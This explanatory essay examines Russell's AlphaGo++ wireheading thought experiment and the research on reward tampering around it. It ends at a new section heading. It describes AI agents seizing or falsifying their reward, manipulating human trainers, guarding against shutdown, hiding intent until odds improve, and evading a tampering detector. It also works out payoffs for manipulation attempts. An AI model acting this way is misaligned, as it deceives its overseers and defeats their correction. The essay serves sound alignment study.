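# Russell's AlphaGo wireheading thought experiment in Human Compatible

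## What does Russell say about AlphaGo and wireheading?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a thought experiment about AlphaGo to consider whether a program that learns by earning a numerical reward might take control of the reward instead of doing its task. The thought experiment appears on pages 205 to 208 of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping very capable artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. AlphaGo is the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Russell holds that AlphaGo cannot seize its reward, but that a much more intelligent version, which he calls AlphaGo++, would do so if its designers had built it to maximize its reward signal.

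### Reinforcement learning and AlphaGo's training

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Formally, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a value to each step in which action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. The objective is to maximise the expected sum of these values, sometimes with later ones counting for less. Designers use the function to specify a task. For a board game, they can set the reward to zero on every move but the last and base the last reward on the final position.

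DeepMind did this with AlphaGo, though only after a first stage without any reward. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe it, the team began by training a neural network to imitate people. From 30 million positions on an online Go server the network learned to predict the human player's next move, and it was right 57 percent of the time on positions held back for testing. Then came reinforcement learning. The team copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The training code changed the network's weights ρ (its adjustable internal numbers) according to the rule

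Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and z is the game's result. After a win the moves played become more probable; after a loss, less.

A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a given position, using another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. During a match, AlphaGo combines these parts in a lookahead search that simulates many continuations. It scores the positions it reaches partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly to see who wins, then makes the move the search visited most often. The search worked better when the human-imitating network proposed moves than when the reinforcement-trained one did, so the reward shaped the finished player mostly through the value network.

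A later version, AlphaGo Zero, no longer trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from random play and used one network both to propose moves and to estimate the winner. The best network so far played both sides of every training game, and a new one replaced it only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 test games. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

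### The rats

Russell approaches AlphaGo through neuroscience. Early in the book he likens reinforcement learning to the brain's reward system, in which dopamine links pleasant and unpleasant stimuli to behaviour. Evolution could not build in knowledge of which actions would spread an animal's genes, he writes, so it supplied signposts, such as a liking for sweet food. These signposts are imperfect, and an animal can sometimes get the reward without the benefit it normally marks.

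The clearest demonstration came from Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, a report on rats with electrodes in their brains. The discovery was partly luck. An electrode missed its target, and the rat kept going back to the corner where it had received the current, according to Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. Olds later put a hungry rat in a T-shaped runway with food at both ends and stimulated its brain halfway down one arm. The rat stopped there every time and never reached the food.

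Rats could deliver the current to themselves by pressing a pedal in the box. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted about five presses an hour or fewer when the pedal did nothing, and as many as 7,000 an hour when the electrode was in the most responsive region. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks to the feet to reach the pedal than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal.

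Russell cites this article for a rat that pressed its lever, "never stopping to eat or drink, until it collapsed". Olds found roughly this with electrodes in the hypothalamus, where rats kept going as long as "physiological endurance permitted". One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But Russell is describing the extreme cases. With electrodes in the forebrain, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in its single daily hour pressed only 1,000 times in all when it had the pedal for a full day, which Olds took for genuine satiation. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, a later study of rats, recounts other extreme cases, in which animals chose the current over food to the point of starvation. The same study found that rats stimulated continuously for up to six weeks, with no choice to make, lost weight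 only temporarily.

Russell defines wireheading as the tendency of animals to short-circuit normal behaviour in favour of stimulating their own reward system directly. He writes that people with electrodes that let them do this "fare no better", citing a 1963 report of patients stimulating themselves. He then asks whether a reinforcement learner could do something similar.

### Why AlphaGo cannot wirehead

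At first sight, AlphaGo cannot wirehead, since it can get its +1 reward only by winning the simulated game. Russell thinks this is true for two reasons that might not last: the designers have enforced an artificial separation between the program and the world, and AlphaGo "is not very intelligent".

AlphaGo's world is a board of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone. It acts by placing stones on empty points. Its world model, which represents what exists and what its actions change, doesn't include the computer it runs on, its opponent, or the small piece of code that determines who has won. In this model, no move affects that code, and the reward comes, in Russell's phrase, "from outside the universe". He adds that the mathematical model of reinforcement learning makes the same assumption.

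The technical papers mostly support Russell's account. He makes a small omission, since AlphaGo Zero can also pass. A more interesting discrepancy is that the program does use the scoring code. When AlphaGo's search plays a game out to the end, it calls the function that computes the winner, and Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules", scoring included, among the things they gave AlphaGo Zero. But no move in the search has a change in the scoring as its simulated consequence. The search ranks moves by their effects on the Go board, under one scoring rule that stays the same in every branch. Russell's remark that AlphaGo "knows nothing" of the code is therefore loose, but his reason for ruling out wireheading still holds.

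### AlphaGo++

Russell next gives the imagined successor something to gain. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the win rate stays around 50 percent however strong the program becomes. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward per game is

½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0

and better Go does nothing to raise it. If somebody rewrote the scoring code to return +1 every time, the average would be 1.

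The 50 percent figure fits AlphaGo Zero, whose best network played itself, better than it fits the original AlphaGo. The 2016 program trained against earlier versions of itself, which an improving network should beat more often than not. Silver and colleagues report that the reinforcement-trained network won over 80 percent of its games against the human-imitating network it had started from. The difference matters little to the thought experiment, because a program that wins 80 percent of its games averages a reward of 0.6 and could still gain more by some other route.

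Russell imagines AlphaGo++, a program whose design is closer to that of a human-level system. It drops the assumption that the Go board is all that exists, because that assumption doesn't explain, for instance, what "physics" carries out its decisions or where the opponent's moves come from. Through experiments, it works out the laws of the computer it runs on and of its own code, much as people have come to understand the cosmos and, to some extent, their own minds. Such a system is hard to explain unless other beings exist, so AlphaGo++ tries out patterns of stones to see whether those beings can interpret them. It develops a language of patterns and eventually persuades them to reprogram its reward signal so that it always gets +1.

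In the story, AlphaGo++ only ever places stones and never breaks into the computer. People read the board and change the code, so the separation the designers enforced fails when someone outside responds to what the program does. Russell compares this to the "Oracle AI" of his sixth chapter, a proposal to seal a machine off from the world and let it only answer questions.

Russell does not try to show how likely any of this is. He does not estimate how much a learner could infer about human beings from games of Go against itself, or explain why the people would agree to the change. He concludes that "a sufficiently capable AlphaGo++ that is designed as a reward-signal maximizer will wirehead". The word "sufficiently" makes this claim hard to disprove, because if some very strong program did not wirehead, one could always answer that it was not capable enough.

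The conclusion also depends on Russell's stipulation that AlphaGo++ is a reward-signal maximizer, an agent that chooses its actions by how much reward signal it predicts they will bring. He uses the real AlphaGo as an example of a system that does not wirehead, and he does not claim that more training would change this. On pages 209 and 210, he calls it "an oversimplification" to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, and prefers to describe it as the product of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. For example, when AlphaGo's search finds that every move loses against perfect play, it picks a move more or less at random and sets no traps for a fallible opponent. Russell makes this point in a discussion of machines that design their own successors, and he does not apply it to the wireheading passage.

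### When people supply the reward

A Go program that cheats is a minor problem compared with what Russell calls "the real issue", which arises when the reward comes from human beings instead of scoring code. Suppose developers hope to make an AI system behave well by having people give it feedback, with approval as the reward. Russell writes that the "inevitable result" is that the system works out how to control those people and forces them to give it the highest reward all the time.

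Russell grants that this would be pointless self-delusion, but he thinks it follows from the way reinforcement learning is defined. The method works as long as the system can never modify the process that provides its reward. It fails once the system and that process "inhabit the same universe", as a machine and its human trainers do. He refers readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau for the mathematics and to a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for one possible solution. He thinks the problem arises because the standard approach confuses the reward signal with the actual reward, when the signal only carries information about that reward.

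This claim is broader than the one about AlphaGo++, which was "designed as a reward-signal maximizer". Here Russell speaks of an AI system trained through reinforcement learning with human feedback, and no longer specifies that it is designed to maximize a reward signal. The two claims are equivalent only if training a system with reward produces a system that chooses its actions for the sake of reward. He gives no argument for that in these pages, and without one "inevitable" is too strong.

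### The standard model, and the argument without AlphaGo

The passage is part of Russell's larger argument against what he calls the standard model, in which people give machines a fixed objective to optimize. Reinforcement learning is one instance of this model. Russell's other examples are minimizing a cost function in control engineering, designing policies to maximize welfare in economics, and minimizing expected loss in statistics (page 10). A controller for an insulin pump also fits the model, though it need not learn from a reward signal.

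Russell says the usual problem with the standard model is that people give a capable machine the wrong objective and it achieves it, as in the stories where the third wish has to undo the first two. Nobody in those stories tampers with a signal. Another of his examples is closer to wireheading. On pages 8 and 9, he argues that social media algorithms that choose content, built to maximize clicks, learn to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. These algorithms change the users without falsifying the click count.

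Russell discusses AlphaGo in the eighth chapter, after he has begun to set out his alternative, the assistance game, in which a machine serves a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. Just before the rats, he discusses a robot whose owner has asked it for coffee. He argues that the robot should take the order as evidence about what she wants, not as a goal to achieve at any cost, or it may travel two hundred miles across a desert for coffee. In the wireheading passage, he extends this argument from orders to rewards.

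Russell made the core of the argument before the book, without using AlphaGo as an example. It appears on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, from a talk he gave in January 2017. He argued that in a real problem the rewards come from the environment, so the agent hijacks the mechanism that generates them. He concluded that the mathematical framework is wrong, because "reward signals are not actual rewards". In his account, a reward signal is a human action that gives information about the true reward, and hijacking the mechanism loses that information.

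Russell makes the same argument in his 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Because the human and the robot are part of one environment, he writes, the robot can maximize its reward "by modifying the human". He calls this wireheading and attributes it to a fundamental flaw in the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. He also objects that people may be unable to put an accurate number on what they value, even for events they have just seen, so a trainer could send the wrong signal even if no machine had manipulated them. The AlphaGo passage does not include this second objection.

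Neither text mentions Go. Russell added the computer, the inferred beings and the language of stones for the book. Finding these details far-fetched does not refute the 2017 argument, which requires only an agent that maximizes its reward signal and can influence whatever produces that signal.

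## Why would a reward maximizer take control of its reward signal?

If AlphaGo++ really is a reward-signal maximizer, whether it would wirehead depends on whether trying would gain it more reward than it would lose. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the 2011 paper Russell refers readers to for the mathematics, treats the problem this way. It gives four idealized agents a device for rewriting their own inputs and works out which of them would use it.

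### The delusion box

The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter programs among those left, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it planned without mistakes.

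Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner part, where the task is, and a "delusion box" that stands between the task and the agent. If the inner environment produces the observation o′, the agent receives

o = d(o′)

where d is a small program that the agent writes as part of its own action. At the start, d passes everything on unchanged.

The agents differ only in what gives them utility. The reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to report 1 every time. A goal-seeking agent gets utility from observing that it has reached a goal, so it feeds itself the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal. An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation programs the box to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments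 as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything new about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau also estimate how confident the reinforcement learner must be. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it would earn by honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), if one generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward whenever there is no box. The first figure is larger once

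P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For a Go player that wins half its games, r̄ is 0.5 and the threshold is two thirds. This is an upper limit, so the agent might turn to the box sooner. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs, so they don't show how it would come to believe in the box.

### What an attempt is worth

AlphaGo++ has no box ready to hand. It has to win people over with patterns of stones, which takes time and may not work. Suppose it has N games left at even odds, and count 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ordinary play brings N/2. An attempt at persuasion uses up 100 games, in which it earns nothing. With probability p the attempt succeeds and every remaining game pays 1; otherwise the program goes back to ordinary play. The expected total is

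p(N − 100) + (1 − p)(N − 100)/2

which is more than N/2 when p > 100/(N − 100). With 1,000 games left, the attempt pays if its chance of success is above about 0.11. With 100,000 games left, a chance of 0.001 is enough. With 200 or fewer, it never pays. The further ahead the agent looks, the longer the odds it should accept.

This leaves out what people might do after a failed attempt. If they would shut the program down for good, an attempt is worthwhile only if p(N − 100) > N/2. The threshold for p is then about 0.56 for 1,000 games, and it stays above one half however many games remain. If a failure leads to shutdown only one time in ten, the threshold approaches about 0.09 for a very long run. An agent facing a real risk of shutdown would therefore keep playing ordinary Go until its chances improved, and an observer could not tell it from a program that was never going to wirehead.

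### Planning by the present rule

A second planner has the same world model and the same 1,000 games, but it scores imagined futures by its current rule for a win. It predicts that the attempt would change the scoring code and leave 900 games at even odds. Under the current rule, a lost game is still a loss whatever number the new code returns, so the planner expects 450 wins instead of 500 and declines the attempt even if it is certain to succeed.

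Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formalize this difference in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of a 2019 paper. A standard agent planning at time k maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. Each future state is therefore scored by the reward function in place when it occurs. Under the alternative, which they call current-RF optimization (RF for reward function), the agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Its actions can change later settings but not Θₖ, so it gains nothing by tampering.

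In the running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by moving onto certain squares. A standard agent gets the most reward by changing the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collecting both.

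An agent that plans by its present rule has no incentive to wirehead, but it can still have an incentive to resist correction. If it takes into account that a corrected rule would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present rule will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

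*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a shorter piece by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an experiment in a similar grid. A standard learner soon discovered how to tamper with its reward and earned more of it, while the agent that used its current reward rule collected more diamonds. Everitt and his colleagues expect that engineers could fairly easily convert most learners that plan with a world model to the second design, but that learners without a world model would be harder to convert.

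The method protects the rule but not the information the rule receives. A planner that uses its current rule to judge a camera image of the board could still gain by holding a picture of a won game in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which the delusion box represents. Bill Hibbard's answer is to calculate the payoff from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

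AlphaGo's search uses a single scoring rule, so it is closer to the planner that doesn't take control of its reward signal. Neither the search nor the value network would score a plan higher for changing the code. But the value network learns from recorded results, so if someone rewrote the code to always return +1 and training continued, the network would learn to rate every position as won.

A richer world model does not by itself turn AlphaGo into AlphaGo++, because a program could understand its own computer perfectly and still score futures by the rules of Go. The designers would also have to make it score futures by the reward signal it predicts, which is in effect what Russell stipulates. A program designed this way has a reason to wirehead, and greater intelligence makes wireheading feasible.

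### The message and what it refers to

People build the riskier design because, outside games, they often can't write down the rule, and the agent has to work out from its rewards what it should do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from this situation and give the fullest statement of Russell's conclusion. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate "the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

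Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both what Cohen calls the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is false, and from then on the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

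The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
- It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
- Testing the two models costs little.
- With a rich enough set of actions, some way of securing control over the reward probably exists.
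- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

As a remedy, one of the interviewers proposes covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message also needs a physical channel, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which is more complicated but still fits the data. He concedes that enough measures like this might make the agent disregard the proximal model altogether, and says he would like people to investigate the idea.

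Cohen and Hutter (2020) also describe an exception in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the world models it finds plausible. As long as those models include a benign one, in which tampering would only displease the operators, the agent judges tampering to be bad and never runs the experiment. They call this reassurance informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. A short planning horizon also blocks the argument, because a test would take up too much of the time the agent cares about, which is why the attempt was worthless with 200 games left.

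The six assumptions are more informative than Russell's "sufficiently capable" because a critic can say which one fails for a given system. Cohen himself identifies the one that fails for a program that has only ever played a board game.

### Can a Go program find out that there is an outside world?

He uses chess as an example. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says the hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the hypothesis that there is a planet Earth with a computer that simulates chess and gives reward when it registers a win. An agent that plans rationally would spend no time on the second hypothesis. He adds that picking pawn moves to send a message to people watching would be "tricky".

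The same objection applies to Go, and it is the most serious problem with Russell's story. In self-play, the rules predict every change on the board, and the opponent's moves come from a network that the program could know as well as its own. A learner that rates hypotheses by how well they predict therefore has no need to look for a "physics" behind the board, as Russell's AlphaGo++ does. AlphaGo++'s experiments do not help either, because every stone it places produces the position the rules predict.

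AIXI's way of weighing hypotheses shows how large the handicap can be. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Suppose that describing the outside world takes only 100 bits more than describing the rules of Go, about as much as a dozen letters of text. Without evidence in its favour, the hypothesis that there is an outside world then has a weight about 10³⁰ times smaller. Persuasion can't succeed if there is nobody to persuade, so p can't be higher than that weight, and the Go program would need more than 10³² games ahead of it for the attempt to increase its expected reward.

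Other kinds of training would give the program more evidence of a world outside the game. The original AlphaGo began by imitating people, though it often failed to predict their next move. A much better learner might find signs of the players in the moves it missed, such as habits that some of them share or mistakes that become more common late in a game. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, so it would have to rely on accidents, such as a hardware fault that altered the board in a way the rules forbid. Russell doesn't mention any such accidents. His account takes the stagnant 50 percent win rate from pure self-play, but inferring the existence of other beings would be much easier for a program trained on human games.

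This counts against the language of stones but not against Russell's general claim. A language model is trained on human writing, which explicitly describes computers, programmers and reward signals. An agent that works in the physical world encounters people and instruments every day, and its designers can't leave them out of its world model without making it useless.

### Rewards from the real world

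David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo paper, has proposed building agents of that second kind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that earlier reinforcement learners mastered "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", such as Go, but not open-ended ones. They want agents that learn over long periods from rewards measured in the world. A health assistant might earn reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results. The agent would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, "including predicting reward". Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the programme without starting from any human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

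This removes both things that kept AlphaGo from wireheading. The agent is now in the same world as the devices that produce its reward, and its planner maximizes predicted reward instead of applying a fixed rule for a win. The change also makes Cohen's two models hard to tell apart, because "the user is fitter" and "the tracker reports more steps" predict the same reward as long as nobody interferes with the tracker.

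Byrnes (2025), who works on the alignment of reinforcement learners that plan with a world model, objects on these grounds in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The health assistant could strap the tracker to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise without end, and the tutor could bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. The paint shaker and the bribe count as tampering because they falsify the measurement. The forced exercise really does raise the step count, so it would be a problem even with a tracker that nobody could fool.

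To correct mistakes, Silver and Sutton would have users report how satisfied they are, and the system would use these reports to adjust how it combines the measurements into a reward. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that such a system would notice people's distress and change course, though he says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if happiness signals are part of the reward, the agent can earn more reward by forcing or modifying people to give them. Russell makes the same argument about human feedback. Byrnes also thinks that adjusting the mixture of measurements does not help if every reward function the system could choose leads to dangerous behaviour.

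His examples are possibilities, not predictions about a particular system, and they assume an agent that can carry out such plans. He also notes that agents of this type usually judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value and use the actual reward only afterwards, so the estimate and the reward can differ. But a designer who wants to rule out his examples has to identify which part of the proposal prevents them, and user feedback is another signal the agent can influence.

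### Would a wireheaded machine be harmless?

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has proposed, half in jest, a "Lebowski theorem", according to which no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. The name comes from the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. This view is less worrying, because if it is right, AlphaGo++ would cause no more trouble once it had its string of +1s.

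The objection is correct that such a machine would stop doing its job, but the machine would still have something to do. Once every game gives a reward of 1, it can get more reward only by playing more games, and people may still turn it off. If the risk of shutdown before each game is 1 in 1,000, the machine can expect about 1,000 more games. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 would raise that to about 10,000.

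Ring and Orseau reach this result in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that lets the reward drop to zero. The reinforcement learner with a delusion box then receives a reward of 1 at every step for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still read the rest of its observations and watch for threats. Unlike the rats that starved at the pedal, a planner with a long horizon would have stopped to eat.

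In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests to Cohen that an agent clever enough to seize power could more easily edit its own memory. Cohen answers that if the agent did only this, it would expect people to notice and shut it down, so it would also have to secure the computer. He thinks it would then keep removing smaller and smaller risks, even building a defence against comets, because its objective has no stopping point. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

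That conclusion needs stronger assumptions about the agent than the reply to Bach does. A comet defence might raise the chance of lasting reward from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent, which would motivate only an agent that plans very far ahead and gives no weight to effort. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave like this. He also doubts that a moderately capable one would try, since people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad, and it would lose the reward it was trying to protect.

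## Would a trained system want its reward signal at all?

The agents that use the delusion box pursue reward because Ring and Orseau defined them that way. Nobody sets a trained neural network's aims that directly, so it might not choose its actions to get reward.

In a 2019 review of *Human Compatible*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, counted the wireheading passage and the remarks on AlphaGo's purpose among the best parts of the book. He later added a warning that the review had treated reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception he said could seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. Turner was correcting his own review, but Russell's claim about human feedback relies on the same assumption.

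### What reward does to a network

Turner argued in 2022 that reward generally strengthens whatever computations led to it, but does not by itself create computations about reward. In AlphaGo's training, for example, the result of a game changes the network's weights, but the network receives only the board position as input, not the result.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. When the reward arrives, the network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens the parts that recognize rubbish and steer towards it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, and it can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it bases its decisions on what happens to the rubbish, it even has a reason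 to leave the button alone, since pressing it would lead the robot to keep pressing it and stop clearing up. Turner thinks most people similarly avoid wireheading because they have come to care about other things and can foresee losing them.

Turner also answers two common arguments for expecting training to produce reward maximizers. The first is that certain learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the behaviour with the most reward. These proofs assume that the learner tries everything often enough, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for systems that get reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes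 without producing animals that pursue this as a goal, as Russell also points out.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler had argued that the reinforcement learning system, which applies the rewards, is separate from the agent it trains, and that this agent need not seek reward.

Turner limits his main argument to methods that adjust a network directly, without planning in a world model. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead and that some people care about reward for its own sake.

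### How far Russell agrees

The wireheading passage understates how much Russell agrees that a trained system might not want its reward signal. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that two popular kinds of reinforcement learner, Q-learning and policy-search agents, "don't even have a representation of the objective at all", even though the reward signal defines that objective during training.

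This applies more to policy search, the method behind AlphaGo's training rule, than to Q-learning. A Q-learner predicts how much reward will follow from each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but it does not model where the reward comes from.

Russell and Turner draw different conclusions. In the interview, Russell says that such a machine cannot ask whether its objective is wrong, and he still calls it "just an optimizer of that objective", a description Turner rejects. *Human Compatible* is closer to Turner's view. After explaining why winning is not quite AlphaGo's purpose, Russell writes that discussions which begin by supposing that a robot has some purpose are good for intuition but "cannot lead to theorems about real machines". The AlphaGo++ story is a discussion of this kind, with a high reward signal as the supposed purpose.

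Turner's objection therefore does not affect the conclusion about AlphaGo++, whose designers made it a reward-signal maximizer, but it does undermine Russell's prediction of an "inevitable result" for systems trained on human feedback. Such a system might pursue approval, the things that usually earned approval, or some mixture of the two, and one has to study the system to find out which.

### Why a capable system might pursue reward anyway

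Designers can build a system to aim at reward. A planner that rates futures by predicted reward, like the one Silver and Sutton propose, does this regardless of its earlier training. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum in response to Turner, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

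Part of this dispute is over what "target" means. AlphaGo's search aims at wins, which earned reward in training, but not at the number the scoring code returns. Only a system that aimed at that number would have a reason to wirehead.

Another argument applies even to systems without an explicit planner. *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay, treats reward-seeking as one of several simple aims that would do well throughout training. Turner's red object can stand in for reward in a maze, but not when a model is writing code or sonnets. A model trained on many kinds of task would need a different substitute for each, whereas the aim of scoring well covers them all. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward.

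The essay's wider term, fitness-seeker, also includes a system that cares only about the reward for its current action. In ordinary use this system would behave like any other reward-seeker, but it would have less to gain from a long plan to take control. Alex Mallen judged in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) that the misalignment of current models was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking.

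Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He had reasoned that a learner could not seek reward early on, because it would not yet have the concept, and that it would already have other motives by the time it did. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that seek it before its reinforcement learning begins, so that training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

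He has also specified what would prove him wrong. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would have to leave a task undone to get a higher reward signal, rather than finish it without the reward, more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself. Finding an unintended way to satisfy a badly specified task would not count.

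### Experiments that put the reward within reach

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world where an agent can physically tamper with its reward. The agent moves around a room collecting apples. Its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks in the room rather than sent through a protected channel, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper from the same DeepMind team, reports the main results. The team placed agents in a room with small apples worth 1 point and a large one worth 10 behind a locked door. An agent that received the true reward directly averaged 14.8 points per episode. A standard learner that read its reward from the blocks went straight to them and ignored the apples. It tampered with the blocks in 78 percent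 of episodes and averaged 1.0 points.

This system took control of its reward process without needing to understand it first. It could run into the blocks while exploring, and moving them changed the reward far more than an apple did, so training reinforced moving them. Turner's account predicts the same result when a system can reach the button early in training. He advised keeping the button away from a system until the system could foresee the effects of pressing it.

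Punishing the agent did not stop the tampering. The team trained a second network to recognize tampering, then used it to subtract reward and cut episodes short. The agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

The team had more success by changing which action received the credit. In their method, called decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, k. If tampering adds an amount c to the rating, the change to the network's weights is proportional to

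(δ(s, k) + c) · ∂ log p(k|s) / ∂ρ

where δ(s, k) is the honest rating of k in state s, p(k|s) is the probability that the policy gives to k, and ρ stands for the weights, as in AlphaGo's rule. Since c depends on the action carried out and not on k, and ∂ log p(k|s) / ∂ρ averages to zero over the agent's choices of k, the effect of c cancels on average. Moving the blocks still raises the rating, but training gives that action no credit for it.

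An agent trained this way tampered in 6 percent of episodes, as often as the agent with the true reward, and averaged 13.7 points. It tampered in 18 percent of episodes when it received ratings of the actions it actually took. The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Persuading the supervisor to like one particular action would violate this assumption, and so would many other realistic kinds of manipulation, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

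Language models have also tampered with their reward in experiments, though rarely. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model access to the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote that code in fewer than one trial in 500. It did so only after they had trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse kinds of cheating.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering much easier by letting models grade themselves. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In the first condition, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

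On summaries, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under outside grading. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92. Part of this gap was ordinary overconfidence, since it was already about 0.55 when the grades did not affect its reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-graded reward produced a gap of only about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of the answers right.

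The models here had complete control of their reward, but they didn't have to seize it, because the experimenters had made it part of their output. Training would favour high grades even in a model with no concept of reward. The experiment shows that a reward the learner can set for itself stops measuring performance on the task, but not that the learner wanted reward.

### Models that follow the grader

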